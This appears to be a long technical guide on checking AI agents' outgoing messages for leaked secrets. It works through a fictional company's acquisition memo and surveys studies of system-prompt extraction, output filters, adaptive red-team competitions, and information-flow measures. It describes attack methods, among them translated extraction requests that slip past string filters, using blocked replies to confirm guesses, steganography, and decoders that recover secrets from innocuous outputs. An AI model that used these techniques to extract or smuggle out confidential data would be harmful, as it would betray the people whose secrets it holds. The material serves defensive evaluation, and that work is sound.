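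A warning can come even earlier. In *The Model's Tell*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) add a sentence such as "Based on the above, I will give my system prompt" to a user's request and measure the probability the model assigns to each token of that sentence. Across eleven open models, the score separated unfamiliar attacks from ordinary questions well, with an AUROC of 0.944 to 0.996, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But this method checks whether the request is an attack, so it can miss a secret leaked in reply to a harmless request, such as a manager asking for a meeting recap.

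### When a refusal gives the answer away

As with text E, blocking a message can confirm a guess. Jiang and colleagues showed this with an email assistant whose system prompt set a limit of 100 words. The attacker told the assistant to say "I draft at most 20 words", then tried other numbers up to 200. The assistant repeated most of these sentences, but near 100 the check detected a leak and returned nothing, so the attacker could find the limit by seeing which numbers got no reply.

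PromptKeeper avoids this by writing a new answer with a dummy prompt, which has the same length and language as the real one but contains only general instructions. The dummy prompt doesn't include the real limit, so the model repeats the sentence whatever the number. In the experiment, the attacker then saw the same behavior for every guess.

Arden could similarly replace the memo with an invented one about routine business and have the agent write the email again. If a supplier asks about a rumored purchase, the agent would then reply without knowing about it. But the new email may be wrong, since an agent that hasn't seen the memo might deny the purchase on Arden's behalf. It may also differ in tone or format from emails written with the real context, which a careful recipient could notice. The word-limit test couldn't reveal such differences, because the attacker dictated the whole sentence.

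Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-Fusion*, limit the secret's influence from the start. Their system runs the model with and without the sensitive tokens and blends the two sets of probabilities for each new token:

blended = λ × with the secret + (1 − λ) × without it

The method blends the model's probabilities with and without the secret. It gives the version with the secret the largest weight, λ, that keeps the blend within a set distance of the version without it. When λ is 0, the model writes as if the secret didn't exist. The limit covers paraphrases as well as copies because it applies to probabilities rather than particular words. But someone has to mark every sensitive token first, and for each token it writes, the model has to run once on the public text and once more for each group of secrets.

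### Access to the model and its context

PromptKeeper needs the log-probability of every token in the answer, and companies that sell access to closed models often don't provide these values. Jiang and colleagues suggest estimating them with a smaller open model but haven't tested whether that works. They also estimate the two curves separately for each system prompt. This is practical for a chatbot with fixed instructions but less so for an agent, whose context changes with every file it opens.

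Removing the secret from an agent's context is difficult too. After reading the memo, the agent may have written a plan that mentions Halden. If the company removes the memo but leaves the plan, the model is still likely to write the message, so the memo seems to have had no influence. The company has to remove everything derived from the memo, so it needs a record of what the agent derived from it. NeuroTaint, the tracking system mentioned earlier, also uses a removal test to examine a source's influence.

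### Influence without disclosure

Even a perfect comparison would detect influence rather than disclosure. Suppose the memo contains an instruction to staff not to discuss Halden, and the agent replies to a question about the supplier with "I'm afraid I can't comment on that." The memo has changed the reply completely, but the supplier doesn't learn the price or the date. Disclosure can also happen without influence from the document, as with John Doe's address.

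| | Recipient learns the secret | Recipient doesn't learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Document changed the message | Text B, the paraphrase | "I'm afraid I can't comment on that" |
| Document didn't change the message | An address the model knew from training | An email about lunch |

The line between the two depends on the recipient. By Bayes' rule, if a message is 15 times as likely with the memo as without it, a reader who knew the model's exact probabilities should multiply the odds that the memo exists by 15. An ordinary supplier can't make that calculation. However, in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) trained software to recover secrets from answers that never state them.

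For everyday email, Arden could run the comparison in both directions. Scoring text D with and without the memo would show whether the memo affected the advice, and measuring how much easier the purchase is to guess after reading text D would show whether the advice reveals the purchase.

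## Testing a check on rewritten text and setting its threshold

A threshold that works for one company may not work for another, so Arden has to test a check on its own kinds of secrets, in the forms an agent is likely to send.

The test has six steps:

1. Collect secrets of every kind: fixed strings, records, facts and conclusions.
2. Write seven versions of each, from an exact copy to a bare conclusion.
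3. Add harmless messages on the same subjects, and public texts that state the same facts.
4. Grade each message by what a reader can learn from it.
5. Choose a false-positive rate, set the threshold to match, and measure recall separately for each kind of rewriting.
6. Let someone who can see how the check responds try to get a secret past it.

### Seven versions of each secret

Expired secrets work well for testing because a mistake does no harm. Arden could use keys it has replaced and a purchase it announced last year. It should change the names and figures in the announcement, because a language model may have seen the real ones in training.

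The Halden memo would produce versions like these:

| Version | Example |
|---|---|
| Copy | Text A, the memo's own sentence |
| Light edit | "Arden Foods will be buying Halden Systems for $84m and will announce this on March 12." |
| Paraphrase | Text B |
| Repeated paraphrase | "Our takeover of the software supplier, for roughly 85 million, should be in the news before mid-March." |
| Translation | "Arden Foods va racheter Halden Systems pour 84 millions de dollars et l'annoncera le 12 mars." |
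| Summary | Text C, inside its email about the staff day |
| Bare conclusion | Text D, the advice to wait |

For the repeated paraphrase, a model rewrites its own output several times. Someone then has to check which facts survived, because rewriting can remove a secret, as it did in the Project Titan example. A version that no longer reveals anything belongs with the harmless messages.

Test cases for bare conclusions are the hardest to write. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) describes 1,000 tasks in which an agent can choose from six tools. Some of the tools return a fragment of private information along with what the task needs, and the sensitive conclusion can be drawn only by combining several fragments. The testers know that conclusion in advance, so they can record whether the agent states it. For a similar test, Arden could put the directors' trip to Halden's head office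 in one file and a press-room booking for 12 March in another, then ask the agent for an email about catering.

The people who build the check shouldn't write all the test messages. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (Al Ameen, 2026) describes software that answers questions about companies from public documents. Al Ameen added 235 facts to the records of invented companies, using fixed sentence templates, and improved the software until it recovered 188 of them. A different model then wrote the same facts into interviews, podcasts and analysts' notes, and a separate checker confirmed that 233 were present. Without further changes, the software recovered only 38. A leak check that Arden tuned on its own templates could do just as badly on an agent's emails.

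### Harmless messages on the same subjects

The harmless messages should be hard to tell from leaks. Good choices are emails about renewing the Halden contract, the notice about the Leeds office, and messages about purchases that Arden has already announced. Novels, which CopyShield used for calibration, are too easy to distinguish from leaks.

The false-positive rate for press reports such as text E needs to be measured separately, because the remedy for those false alarms is a list of published news rather than a higher threshold.

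Measuring a low false-positive rate takes many messages. If a check flags none of 3,000 harmless messages, Arden can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 0.1 percent. Most of these messages can come from the company's archive. But the archive may contain real leaks, so someone should read the highest-scoring messages before counting them as false alarms.

### Grading by what a reader can learn

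Many studies measure leaks by word overlap, which can miss nearly all of them. Jawad and Brunel (2025), in *PSM*, tried to extract system prompts from three OpenAI models. Their overlap measure counted a leak only if more than 90 percent of the prompt's words appeared in the same order. In one set of polite requests to GPT-5-mini, it found no leaks, while a model judge found a paraphrase of the prompt in 54 percent of attempts.

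Other tests show a much smaller gap. In *PrivDrift* (2026), which measures how often chatbots reveal a user's secrets, adding a model judge to pattern matching raised the measured leak rate by at most 1.1 percentage points, because most leaks were nearly verbatim. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), using a judge that recognized rewording lowered the share of one model's answers counted as safe by 9.6 points. Word overlap is therefore adequate for models that copy, but a test of rewritten text needs a measure that doesn't depend on copying.

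One such measure splits the secret into single claims and has a model judge whether each claim survived. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) applied it to medical records. After a commercial Microsoft tool had removed names and other identifiers, 74 percent of the information remained, compared with 85 percent in untreated records. A word-overlap measure gave the treated records a privacy score of 0.73 out of 1, only slightly above the 0.71 it gave the untreated records.

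For a leak check, the most direct measure is whether the recipient could answer questions about the secret:

1. Write a question for each fact, with the correct answer and a tolerance. For the Halden price, Arden might accept anything within $5 million of $84 million.
2. Give a reader, either a person or a model, only the outgoing message and what the recipient already knows. The reader answers each question or replies "can't tell".
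3. Have the reader answer the same questions without the message.
4. Count a fact as leaked if the reader gets it right with the message but not without it.
5. Have people check a sample of the grades.

A reader of text B could answer nearly all of these questions, a reader of text C could answer some, and a reader of text D could answer none. For text D, Arden therefore has to ask about the conclusion itself, for example, whether a Halden customer should sign a contract before mid-March.

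The third step corrects for lucky guesses. Al Ameen expresses a reader's score as

share of correct answers = L × R + G

L is the share of questions that the text answers, R is the share of those questions that the reader gets right from the text, and G is the share of all questions that the reader gets right by luck. Suppose a message answers 40 of 100 questions, and the reader gets 30 of those right and guesses another 15 correctly. The score is 45 percent, although the message answers only 40 percent of the questions and the reader learned the answers to only 30 percent from it.

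Guessing can account for most of a score. In Al Ameen's test with sixteen invented companies, the software gave 512 correct answers, but 465 were guesses based on what is usual for a company. Most of these guesses were "no" answers to questions such as whether an acquisition was pending. Arden can reduce this problem by varying the names, prices and dates between test cases, so that no single guess is usually right.

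A wrong answer doesn't prove that a message is safe either. *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface* (2026) compares methods for hiding personal attributes in text. A method that swapped attributes ranked first when the reader didn't know about the swaps, but the same reader recovered the attribute in most cases once told the swapping rule. The paper recommends reporting every reader used, whether it knew how the text had been edited, and how the score changes with the way declined answers are counted.

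Model judges also need checking. In *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, the model judge and a manual review agreed 90.3 percent of the time on task completion and leakage. Agreement can be much lower on subtle cases. In a test in *Facts Without Rules*, software deleted the exact sensitive phrases from 288 outputs from each of two models. An exact search then found no leaks, while a model judge flagged 31 outputs from one model and 39 from the other. Two outside reviewers read 130 of the outputs. They agreed on 10 leaks and disagreed about another 27. The paper treats the human reviews as more reliable because the judge tended to flag any general mention of a sensitive topic. The 10 agreed leaks still show that an exact search was the wrong way to grade this test.

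### Recall for each kind of rewriting

Arden sets the threshold from the scores of its harmless messages, as it would for an embedding check. For a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent on 10,000 harmless messages, at most ten may score above the threshold. Arden then measures recall on secrets that were not used to build or adjust the check. All versions of one memo must be kept together, either in the data used to build and adjust the check or in the test data. Otherwise, the test messages would closely resemble messages used to build or adjust the check.

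Comparing two checks at different false-positive rates can be misleading. Fairoze and colleagues trained a reader to infer private facts from a model's ordinary answers and compared it with a judge that used only the wording. The reader detected 64 percent of the facts and the judge 8 percent. But the reader's false-positive rate, calculated from other figures in the paper, was about 32 percent, against 2.4 percent for the judge. With both at 2.4 percent, the reader detected 14 percent of the facts, which is less than twice the judge's rate instead of eight times.

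A recall figure that combines all kinds of rewriting depends on the share of copies in the test. For example, a string check that catches every copy and light edit but none of the other five versions has a recall of 29 percent if all seven versions are equally common, and at least 90 percent if nine in ten leaks are copies.

Jawad and Brunel measured how translation affects a filter that blocks any answer containing five consecutive words from the system prompt. They ran 59 extraction requests as written, then again with an instruction to answer in another language. A model judge graded the results on a set of synthetic system prompts. The last column gives the share of leaks that the filter removed.

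| Model and type of request | Leaks without filter | Leaks with filter | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, as written | 59% | 3% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, another language | 59% | 48% | 19% |
| GPT-5-mini, as written | 42% | 18% | 57% |
| GPT-5-mini, another language | 35% | 32% | 9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, as written | 27% | 5% | 81% |
| GPT-4o-mini, another language | 17% | 11% | 35% |

The first row alone would make the filter look nearly perfect. The judge counted an answer only if it preserved the prompt's full meaning, so the table doesn't measure partial leaks.

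Measuring recall separately for each version of a secret requires enough examples of each. If a check catches 18 of 20 paraphrases, the 95 percent confidence interval for its recall runs from about 70 to 97 percent. If it catches 90 of 100, the interval narrows to about 83 to 94 percent. The hundred paraphrases should come from many different secrets, because a check tends to catch or miss rewrites of the same memo together.

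### Zero leaks in 15,000 attacks

A study with a seemingly perfect result shows why the grading method matters. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) placed an access token, a database ID and an escalation code in a chatbot's system prompt. They tested nine setups, including one with no defense. A second model attacked the chatbot for up to 500 rounds, writing ten prompts per round and building on the most successful ones.

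One defense was an output filter, ordinary code that blocked any answer containing pieces of the system prompt. The two setups with this filter had no leaks. Every other defense in the long-run test reached a leak score of at least 0.9 out of 1 in fewer than 300 rounds. Deep and colleagues report that the filter had zero leaks across 15,000 attacks, but they describe six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would total 30,000. The lower figure fits three runs of a single setup.

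The leak score also came mainly from a string search. An answer scored 0.30 for each secret it contained verbatim (ignoring case), 0.10 for the chatbot's name, and 0.05 for each sequence of at least seven words from the system prompt. So the filter blocked the same text that the score counted. An answer that paraphrased the instructions, or put spaces between the token's letters, could have passed the filter and scored zero.

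Deep and colleagues acknowledge at the end of the paper that both the filter and the score miss paraphrases, indirect disclosure and encoded text, and they suggest adding a check that compares meaning. They also didn't test attacks that build up over several messages. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and they recommend its tools in the paper.

The result does show that an exact filter outside the model can stop verbatim leaks even when a prompt gets the model to ignore its instructions, because the filter searches for the secret string itself. A company that needs to protect a fixed key should therefore use one. The other defenses still had some value. When Deep and colleagues combined them all without the filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks caused a leak, but none scored above 0.10.

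The experiment also shows that a short test can be misleading. One defense placed security rules at both the start and the end of the prompt. Its worst leak score was 0.05 after 25 rounds but had reached 0.95 by round 277.

The experiment provides almost no evidence for a secret like the Halden purchase. To get some, the testers could give a reader the answers that passed the filter and ask what it could learn from them about the system prompt. They would also have to run the filter on harmless answers, since the paper doesn't report how many of those the filter blocked.

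### Testing against people who adapt

*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier contest, held with a conference on secure machine learning, that graded leaks regardless of their wording. The secret was a random six-character string in a chatbot's system prompt. Teams first built defenses, then tried to extract other teams' secrets. An extraction succeeded when a team submitted the correct string, however the chatbot had revealed it.

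Each defense could combine written instructions, a Python filter and a second language model that edited the answers. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 or Llama-2 70B. The organizers rejected defenses that made the chatbot much less useful, since a chatbot that refused every request would have been unbeatable. Of 72 submitted defenses, 44 passed. The contest had 163 registered teams, and its attack phase produced 137,063 chats.

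Only 4 percent of the chats revealed a secret, but every defense failed at least once. An average over all attempts would have made the defenses look strong, even though a determined team could beat any of them. Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that filtering is extremely difficult even when the defender knows which short string to protect, and expected it to be harder for information with no fixed wording. Successful chats were also more likely to be long. The attacker sent four or more messages in 15 percent of them, compared with about 6 percent of unsuccessful chats.

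The models in that contest are now old, but later adaptive tests have had similar results. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defenses, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Against most of them, the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates between 0.5 and 8.5 percent. These tests cover manipulation of models in general, so the percentages don't carry over to a leak check, but the results are a good reason to distrust any test based only on a fixed list of attacks.

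Even a long search can miss every leak. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, planted secrets in models and recorded the response to each of 4,096 prompts. In 30 combinations of model and secret, at least one prompt caused a leak. A tester who tried only 256 of the prompts, chosen at random, would be expected to find no leak in 41 percent of these 30 cases. When only one of the 4,096 prompts causes a leak, a random sample of 256 misses it 94 percent of the time.

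Arden's tester should know how the check works, see its responses, and be able to converse with the agent. The test report should say how many attempts the tester made and how many succeeded. If the tester finds no leak, Arden has learned only that this tester didn't find one in that many attempts.

### From test results to daily alarms

The false-positive rate that Arden can accept depends on its traffic. Suppose its agents send 100,000 messages a day, 50 of which are leaks, and a check has a recall of 0.9. It then catches 45 leaks a day and misses 5. The number of false alarms depends on the other 99,950 messages:

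| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45 | about 1,000 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 45 | about 100 | 31% |
| 0.01% | 45 | about 10 | 82% |

If a reviewer needs three minutes per alarm, the alarms in the first row would take 52 hours to review each day, and those in the second about 7, which one person could handle.

The table keeps recall at 0.9, but raising a check's threshold to reduce false alarms usually lowers recall too. If recall fell to 0.6 at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the check would catch 30 leaks and miss 20, and its precision would be 23 percent. Arden has to get the recall and false-positive rate from its own test before it chooses a row.

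A second check on the flagged messages can reduce false alarms. If the first check performs as in the top row, and a language model with the error rates of AgentLeak's judge then reads the 1,045 flagged messages, it would keep about 42 of the leaks and 62 of the false alarms, for a precision of 40 percent. In practice there would probably be more false alarms, because the harmless messages the model reads are the ones that most resemble secrets.

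False alarms also add up within a task. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring the share of legitimate sessions that finish without a block. If an agent sends 20 harmless messages during a task and each has an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, 82 percent of tasks finish without one. If the chance is 0.1 percent, 98 percent do. Pfister and colleagues also found that defenses built into the model, such as extra instructions, can make its answers less useful without blocking anything, so a count of blocked sessions can understate the harm to legitimate users.

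### Blocking, holding and logging

What happens after an alarm determines how many false alarms a company can tolerate.

Blocking is best for precise checks, such as an exact match with a live key. It prevents the leak immediately, but a false alarm can stop legitimate work with nobody there to correct it. Blocking can also confirm an attacker's guess. In the 2024 competition, some teams used the defense's reaction to check that they had found the real secret.

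Holding a message for review suits paraphrases and summaries, where a precision of 31 percent may be acceptable, but it is too slow for a live chat. The reviewer should see the suspicious passage next to the secret it resembles, so the reviewer must be allowed to know the secret. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may start approving messages without reading them closely. Arden can test for this by adding a few known leaks to the queue.

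Logging lets every message go out and records any alarms. It can't undo a disclosure, but it is a good way to test a new check, because you can count the false alarms in a week of logs before the check interrupts anyone's work. Arden could combine all three by blocking exact matches, holding messages with high scores and logging those with moderate ones.

Logs are much less useful for finding the leaks that a check missed. The example has 5 missed leaks among about 99,000 unflagged messages. If someone read 1,000 of those messages at random, the chance of finding at least one leak would be about 5 percent. To monitor recall, Arden can have its agents send daily messages containing invented secrets, in all seven versions, to an address it controls and count how many the check catches.

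## What the outgoing text alone cannot show

Better test messages and a well-chosen threshold reduce a content check's errors, but even a perfect reader of outgoing text would make some. The same words can come from different sources, a recipient can know a private code, individually harmless hints can together reveal a secret, and the numbers a model chooses to write can reveal another number that it never writes.

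### The same words from two sources

Suppose one of Arden's agents reads the board memo and writes text B, the paraphrase about the purchase. Another agent, which has never opened the memo, summarizes the newspaper article behind text E and happens to use exactly the same words as text B. Only the first email discloses anything from the memo, but a content check gets the same input both times and so gives the same verdict. It either blocks both emails, including the harmless one, or releases both and misses the leak.

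A better model or a copy of the memo wouldn't change this, because the text and the memo are the same in both cases. Deciding at random doesn't help either, because a check that flags this wording 70 percent of the time stops 70 percent of the harmless emails that use it along with 70 percent of the leaks.

Because the recipient learns the same thing from both emails, it is partly right to say that either both are leaks or neither is. No agent can summarize the article before it is published, and afterwards the recipient could have read about the purchase anyway. A check that has a dated list of published news can therefore resolve many of these pairs.

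Such a list doesn't help with text D, the advice to wait, because the advice could come from either the memo or a new price list, and neither is public. Whether it gives anything away depends on what Arden's agents would have written otherwise. A regular correspondent can learn to infer a coming purchase from the advice if the agents give it only before a purchase, but not if they give it every spring.

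Computer security has a definition of secrecy that makes this comparison explicit. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, called one group of users "noninterfering" with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. The test takes a sequence of commands, deletes those of the first group and runs the system again. For every possible sequence w and every user u in the second group, the following must hold:

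output to u after w = output to u after w without the first group's commands

For Arden, this means running the agent once with the memo and once without it, then comparing what the supplier receives. The definition assumes that a system always responds to the same commands in the same way. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so Arden would have to compare how probable each possible email is with and without the memo, instead of comparing one email from each run.

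*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) explains that nobody can test noninterference on a single run, because whether one run is acceptable depends on what happens in another. One of its examples is a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A second system always outputs the secret bit. If the secret is 1, both systems can output 1, and an observer who sees only that 1 can't tell which system produced it. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys methods for checking rules like noninterference, and all of these methods have to relate several runs to one another.

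Some useful rules can be checked on a single run. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a ban on writing to the network after reading a file. A monitor can enforce this ban without comparing the run to a second one, but it needs access to what the system read as well as what it sent. A record of the agent's sources would likewise distinguish the two identical emails.

The argument from identical texts doesn't show how many errors a check will make. Suppose Arden's agents describe the purchase in 100 emails before the announcement, and 98 draw on the memo. Blocking all 100 blocks only two harmless emails. After the announcement, most such emails will draw on public news, so the same rule will block mainly harmless ones.

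### When the recipient knows a private code

A more general argument comes from Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*. They consider a filter that judges a text by its meaning, and they make three assumptions:

- The filter divides all texts up to some maximum length into permitted and forbidden ones.
- If the filter forbids a text, it must also forbid any encoded version that the recipient can decode.
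- The model can apply any code the recipient describes, and the recipient may know a decoding rule that the filter doesn't.

Their theorem states that such a filter must either permit every text or forbid every text. The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose the filter permits "Thank you for lunch" and forbids "Arden will buy Halden".
2. Consider a code that swaps these two sentences and leaves every other text unchanged. Anyone who knows the code can reverse it by swapping them again.
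3. The model can apply this code, so "Thank you for lunch" may be the encoded form of the forbidden sentence.
4. A recipient who knows the code will decode it. By the second assumption, the filter must therefore forbid "Thank you for lunch", which contradicts the first step.
5. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted text, so once the filter forbids one text, it has to forbid them all.

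Glukhov and colleagues use the same idea but pair whole sets of permitted and forbidden texts. The proof is sound but depends heavily on the third assumption. The filter has to account for every code the recipient could know, including one in which a note about lunch stands for a board decision.

Ordinary paraphrases don't meet that assumption. The recipient needs only English to understand text B, and a language model that checks the email can also process English. When a check misses text B, the cause is a weakness in the check, such as relying on matching words, and a better check may catch it. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect checks to miss paraphrases.

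That is a good reason not to rely on a check when the recipient is working with the agent. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker usually doesn't know in advance what the model will write or what the filter permits. Such an attacker would need a general cipher, which normally produces gibberish, and Arden could block any email that isn't readable. But steganography, which hides a message inside ordinary-looking material, can get around that rule. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) cites proofs that inspecting a text or image can't always reveal a message hidden in it.

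A recipient's private knowledge can also work like a code without anyone intending it. Suppose a supplier asks Tom on the phone whether Arden is buying Halden, and Tom's agent later writes, "The answer to your question is yes." The supplier learns the secret, but a check without a record of the call can't determine what the answer refers to. Arden could hold every such reply for review, but that would also delay many harmless emails.

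A filter that also reads the instructions to the agent may find the code there, and the theorem doesn't cover such filters. Glukhov and colleagues argue that these filters face a different limit. Instructions can contain programs, and by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behavior is acceptable. Strictly, Rice's theorem applies to idealized computers with unlimited memory. A filter could also refuse any instructions it can't interpret, but it would then refuse some legitimate requests.

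### Measuring small disclosures in bits

The theorem treats a text as either permitted or forbidden, but an email can also disclose part of a secret. Researchers in quantitative information flow measure how much. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) gives the basic definition:

leakage = uncertainty before the message − uncertainty after it

If n possibilities are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂(n) bits, so one bit of leakage cuts the number of possibilities in half. Suppose an outsider knows that Arden will buy one of ten companies and considers them all equally likely. A hint that leaves only two of them reveals

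log₂(10) − log₂(2) ≈ 3.3 − 1 = 2.3 bits

Shannon entropy is the usual measure of uncertainty when possibilities aren't equally likely. It is the average of −log₂(p), where p is the probability of each possibility. It can be misleading for a secret that someone can exploit with one correct guess. Suppose the outsider gives one company a 50 percent chance and spreads the other 50 percent evenly over 1,024 companies. The Shannon entropy is 6 bits, the same as for 64 equally likely companies, yet the outsider's first guess is right half the time.

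Min-entropy leakage, the subject of *Some Recent Results on Min-Entropy Leakage* (Smith, 2012), avoids this problem by measuring the chance of guessing correctly in one try. In the first example, the hint raises that chance fivefold, from one in ten to one in two, so the leakage is log₂(5), which is also about 2.3 bits. The two measures agree there because the companies are equally likely. For a planned takeover, the chance of a correct guess is usually the more useful measure.

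Messages that each look harmless can together reveal a whole secret. Suppose five of the ten companies make software, two of those five are in York, and only one of those two has a green logo. Arden's agents write three emails to an events firm, which suspects that the guests at an upcoming event are from the company Arden wants to buy.

| Sentence in the email | Companies left | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
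| "Several of our guests will be software people." | 5 | 1.0 bit |
| "They will arrive on the morning train from York." | 2 | 1.3 bits |
| "Could the second banner be green, to match their logo?" | 1 | 1.0 bit |

The total is 3.3 bits, enough to identify the company. A policy that limits each message to 1.5 bits would allow all three messages. *Belief in Information Flow* describes limits such as "at most k bits" per run of a program as a compromise between banning all information flow and allowing any amount. Such a limit is sensible for one message, but it has to cover the whole correspondence.

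Measuring each message separately can also miss the leak altogether. Suppose one email lists the ten companies in random order, and another contains only the sentence "The board has chosen number 4." Neither email alone helps an outsider guess the target, so each leaks zero bits, but together they leak all 3.3 bits. This is another reason to keep a record of what each recipient has received. Goguen and Meseguer called such inference from permitted information the aggregation problem and stated that noninterference didn't address it.

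Subtracting uncertainties can give odd results for a single message. Suppose an outsider is seven-eighths sure that Arden will buy Company X and gives two other companies a chance of one-sixteenth each. An email then reveals that the target isn't X. The other two companies are now equally likely, so the outsider's uncertainty rises from 0.67 bits to 1 bit, and the formula gives a negative leakage. Yet the email has raised the chance the outsider gives the right company from one-sixteenth to one-half.

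*A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) addresses this by measuring the old belief against what the outsider now knows. The old belief gave each remaining company a probability of one-sixteenth, or 4 bits of uncertainty. The new belief gives each a probability of one-half, or 1 bit, so the leakage is 3 bits. *Belief in Information Flow* similarly measures a belief's accuracy instead of its certainty.

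Arden can't reliably calculate these numbers for real emails because it would need to know what each recipient already believed and how likely the agent was to write each possible message. Combining messages makes the calculation harder still. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* notes that when a large system's inner workings are unknown, statistics can approximate the leakage of its parts, but calculating the leakage of the whole is infeasible. Bits are more useful for comparing designs, such as free text and a menu of fixed replies, than for scoring daily email.

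### Recovering a number the model never wrote

A message can also leak information through patterns that a human reader would consider meaningless. Fairoze and colleagues tested this on eight commercial models in April 2026. They put a random number in each model's instructions and told the model never to reveal it. All eight refused every direct request for the number.

Fairoze and colleagues then gave the models harmless tasks, such as listing twenty random numbers. For each model and number length, they collected answers for 1,000 secrets and trained small language models, called decoders, to guess the secret from the answers. They tested the decoders on answers held back from training.

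| Length of the secret | Best results | Chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 digit | Full recovery from six models | 10% |
| 2 digits | Full recovery from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% |
| 4 digits | 82% of secrets from Claude Opus 4.6, 44% from Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.01% |
| 8 digits | 41% of individual digits from Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% per digit |

A two-digit number has 6.6 bits of uncertainty. The best decoder used Gemini's answers to reduce this to about 0.5 bits, so the answers leaked about 6.1 bits without revealing the number to an ordinary reader.

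These are best cases, because Fairoze and colleagues chose the most revealing task and decoder for each model and length. The two-digit test was also relatively easy, since every secret in it had appeared in the training data. The four-digit result is stronger evidence because few of its secrets had appeared there, but it required follow-up requests based on the digits already guessed. With fixed requests, recovery from Claude fell from 82 to 44 percent.

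The likely cause is that models avoid the number they have to protect. In a list of random two-digit numbers, each number should appear about once per hundred entries. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the secret number at 37 percent of that rate. Avoiding one number makes others more frequent, and a decoder can learn the resulting pattern.

If avoidance is the cause, a stricter instruction could make the leak worse, and for some models it did. When Claude was given a long, formal confidentiality policy, a decoder recovered 64 percent of its digits. When the instruction was only "Keep it private", the decoder's accuracy fell to 5 percent, which is below chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily under every wording. Shortening the instruction is risky, since a model with weaker instructions might disclose the number openly.

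For two of the eight models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, decoders never beat chance on secrets of four or more digits, though both models leaked some information about shorter numbers. It is unclear whether newer models are more or less vulnerable. In one open model, leakage increased during training, but across the commercial models, capability and leakage were only weakly linked.

Someone using this method against Arden would have to know which model its agent runs on and how many digits the secret has. Arden's instructions would also have to single out that number for protection. When the context contained several numbers of the same length, the decoders recovered only the protected one.

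How much an answer reveals also depends on the task. Answers to open-ended requests for paragraphs, recipes or quizzes revealed almost nothing about two-digit secrets. But in a smaller test with 178 requests from real chatbot users, a decoder identified a single secret digit in 61 percent of cases with Claude, even after Fairoze and colleagues had removed every digit from the answers. Everyday answers can therefore carry a little information about a secret, though one digit is at most 3.3 bits.

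A second experiment used personal facts instead of numbers. Fairoze and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 some facts about an invented user and had it write routine messages. A trained classifier then guessed whether a particular fact had been in the model's context. Its advantage, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, was 0.319, compared with 0.058 for a language model that read the text for disclosures. In one case, the fact was that the user had read two books about adoption. The classifier detected that this fact had been in the context from an email about the user's productivity at work that never mentioned the books.

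This advantage overstates the practical difference, which was much smaller in the earlier comparison at equal false-positive rates. The language model checked only for explicit repetition, and all the facts came from one user profile. The experiment also measured influence rather than disclosure. Fairoze and colleagues didn't try to recover free-text secrets, so they didn't test cases like the Halden purchase.

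In a separate experiment with an active attacker, they extracted complete Social Security numbers from agents running on two of the models.

If the agent can do its task without a PIN or an account number, Arden should keep that number out of the agent's context, so that the answers can't depend on it. Ordinary software can insert the number later if an authorized recipient needs it.

### Limiting what the agent can send

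Keeping a secret out of the context doesn't work when the agent needs it to do its job. Arden can still limit leakage by having the agent choose from a small, fixed set of messages. An agent that answers suppliers might have eight permitted outputs, one of which is to send nothing. The most it can leak is

number of turns × log₂(number of permitted outputs)

With eight possible outputs, the limit is 3 bits per turn. It holds even if the recipient knows a private code, because it depends on the number of possible outputs, not their meaning. The agent also must not choose when to send a reply, since the recipient could learn from the delay.

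By comparison, if each word of a 100-word email could be any of 1,000 words, the email could carry nearly 1,000 bits. Real emails leak far less, because most word choices have nothing to do with a secret. *Formal approaches to information hiding* calls the worst-case leak a system's capacity. A capacity of nearly 1,000 bits is too high to rule out a leak of a secret as short as a company's name.

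Even a small set of permitted replies can leak a secret if the conversation continues. Glukhov and colleagues show that two permitted replies are enough to transmit any secret one bit at a time, given a cooperative model and enough requests. With eight permitted replies, three turns could in principle reveal a two-digit number. Arden therefore has to limit the number of turns as well as the set of replies.

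Glukhov and colleagues also suggest templates with blanks, such as an invoice reminder with spaces for the invoice number and due date. These are more practical than fixed replies, but each blank adds capacity to leak information. If the agent can enter any date in a year, that blank alone can carry 8.5 bits. Arden should have ordinary software fill the blanks from its billing records.

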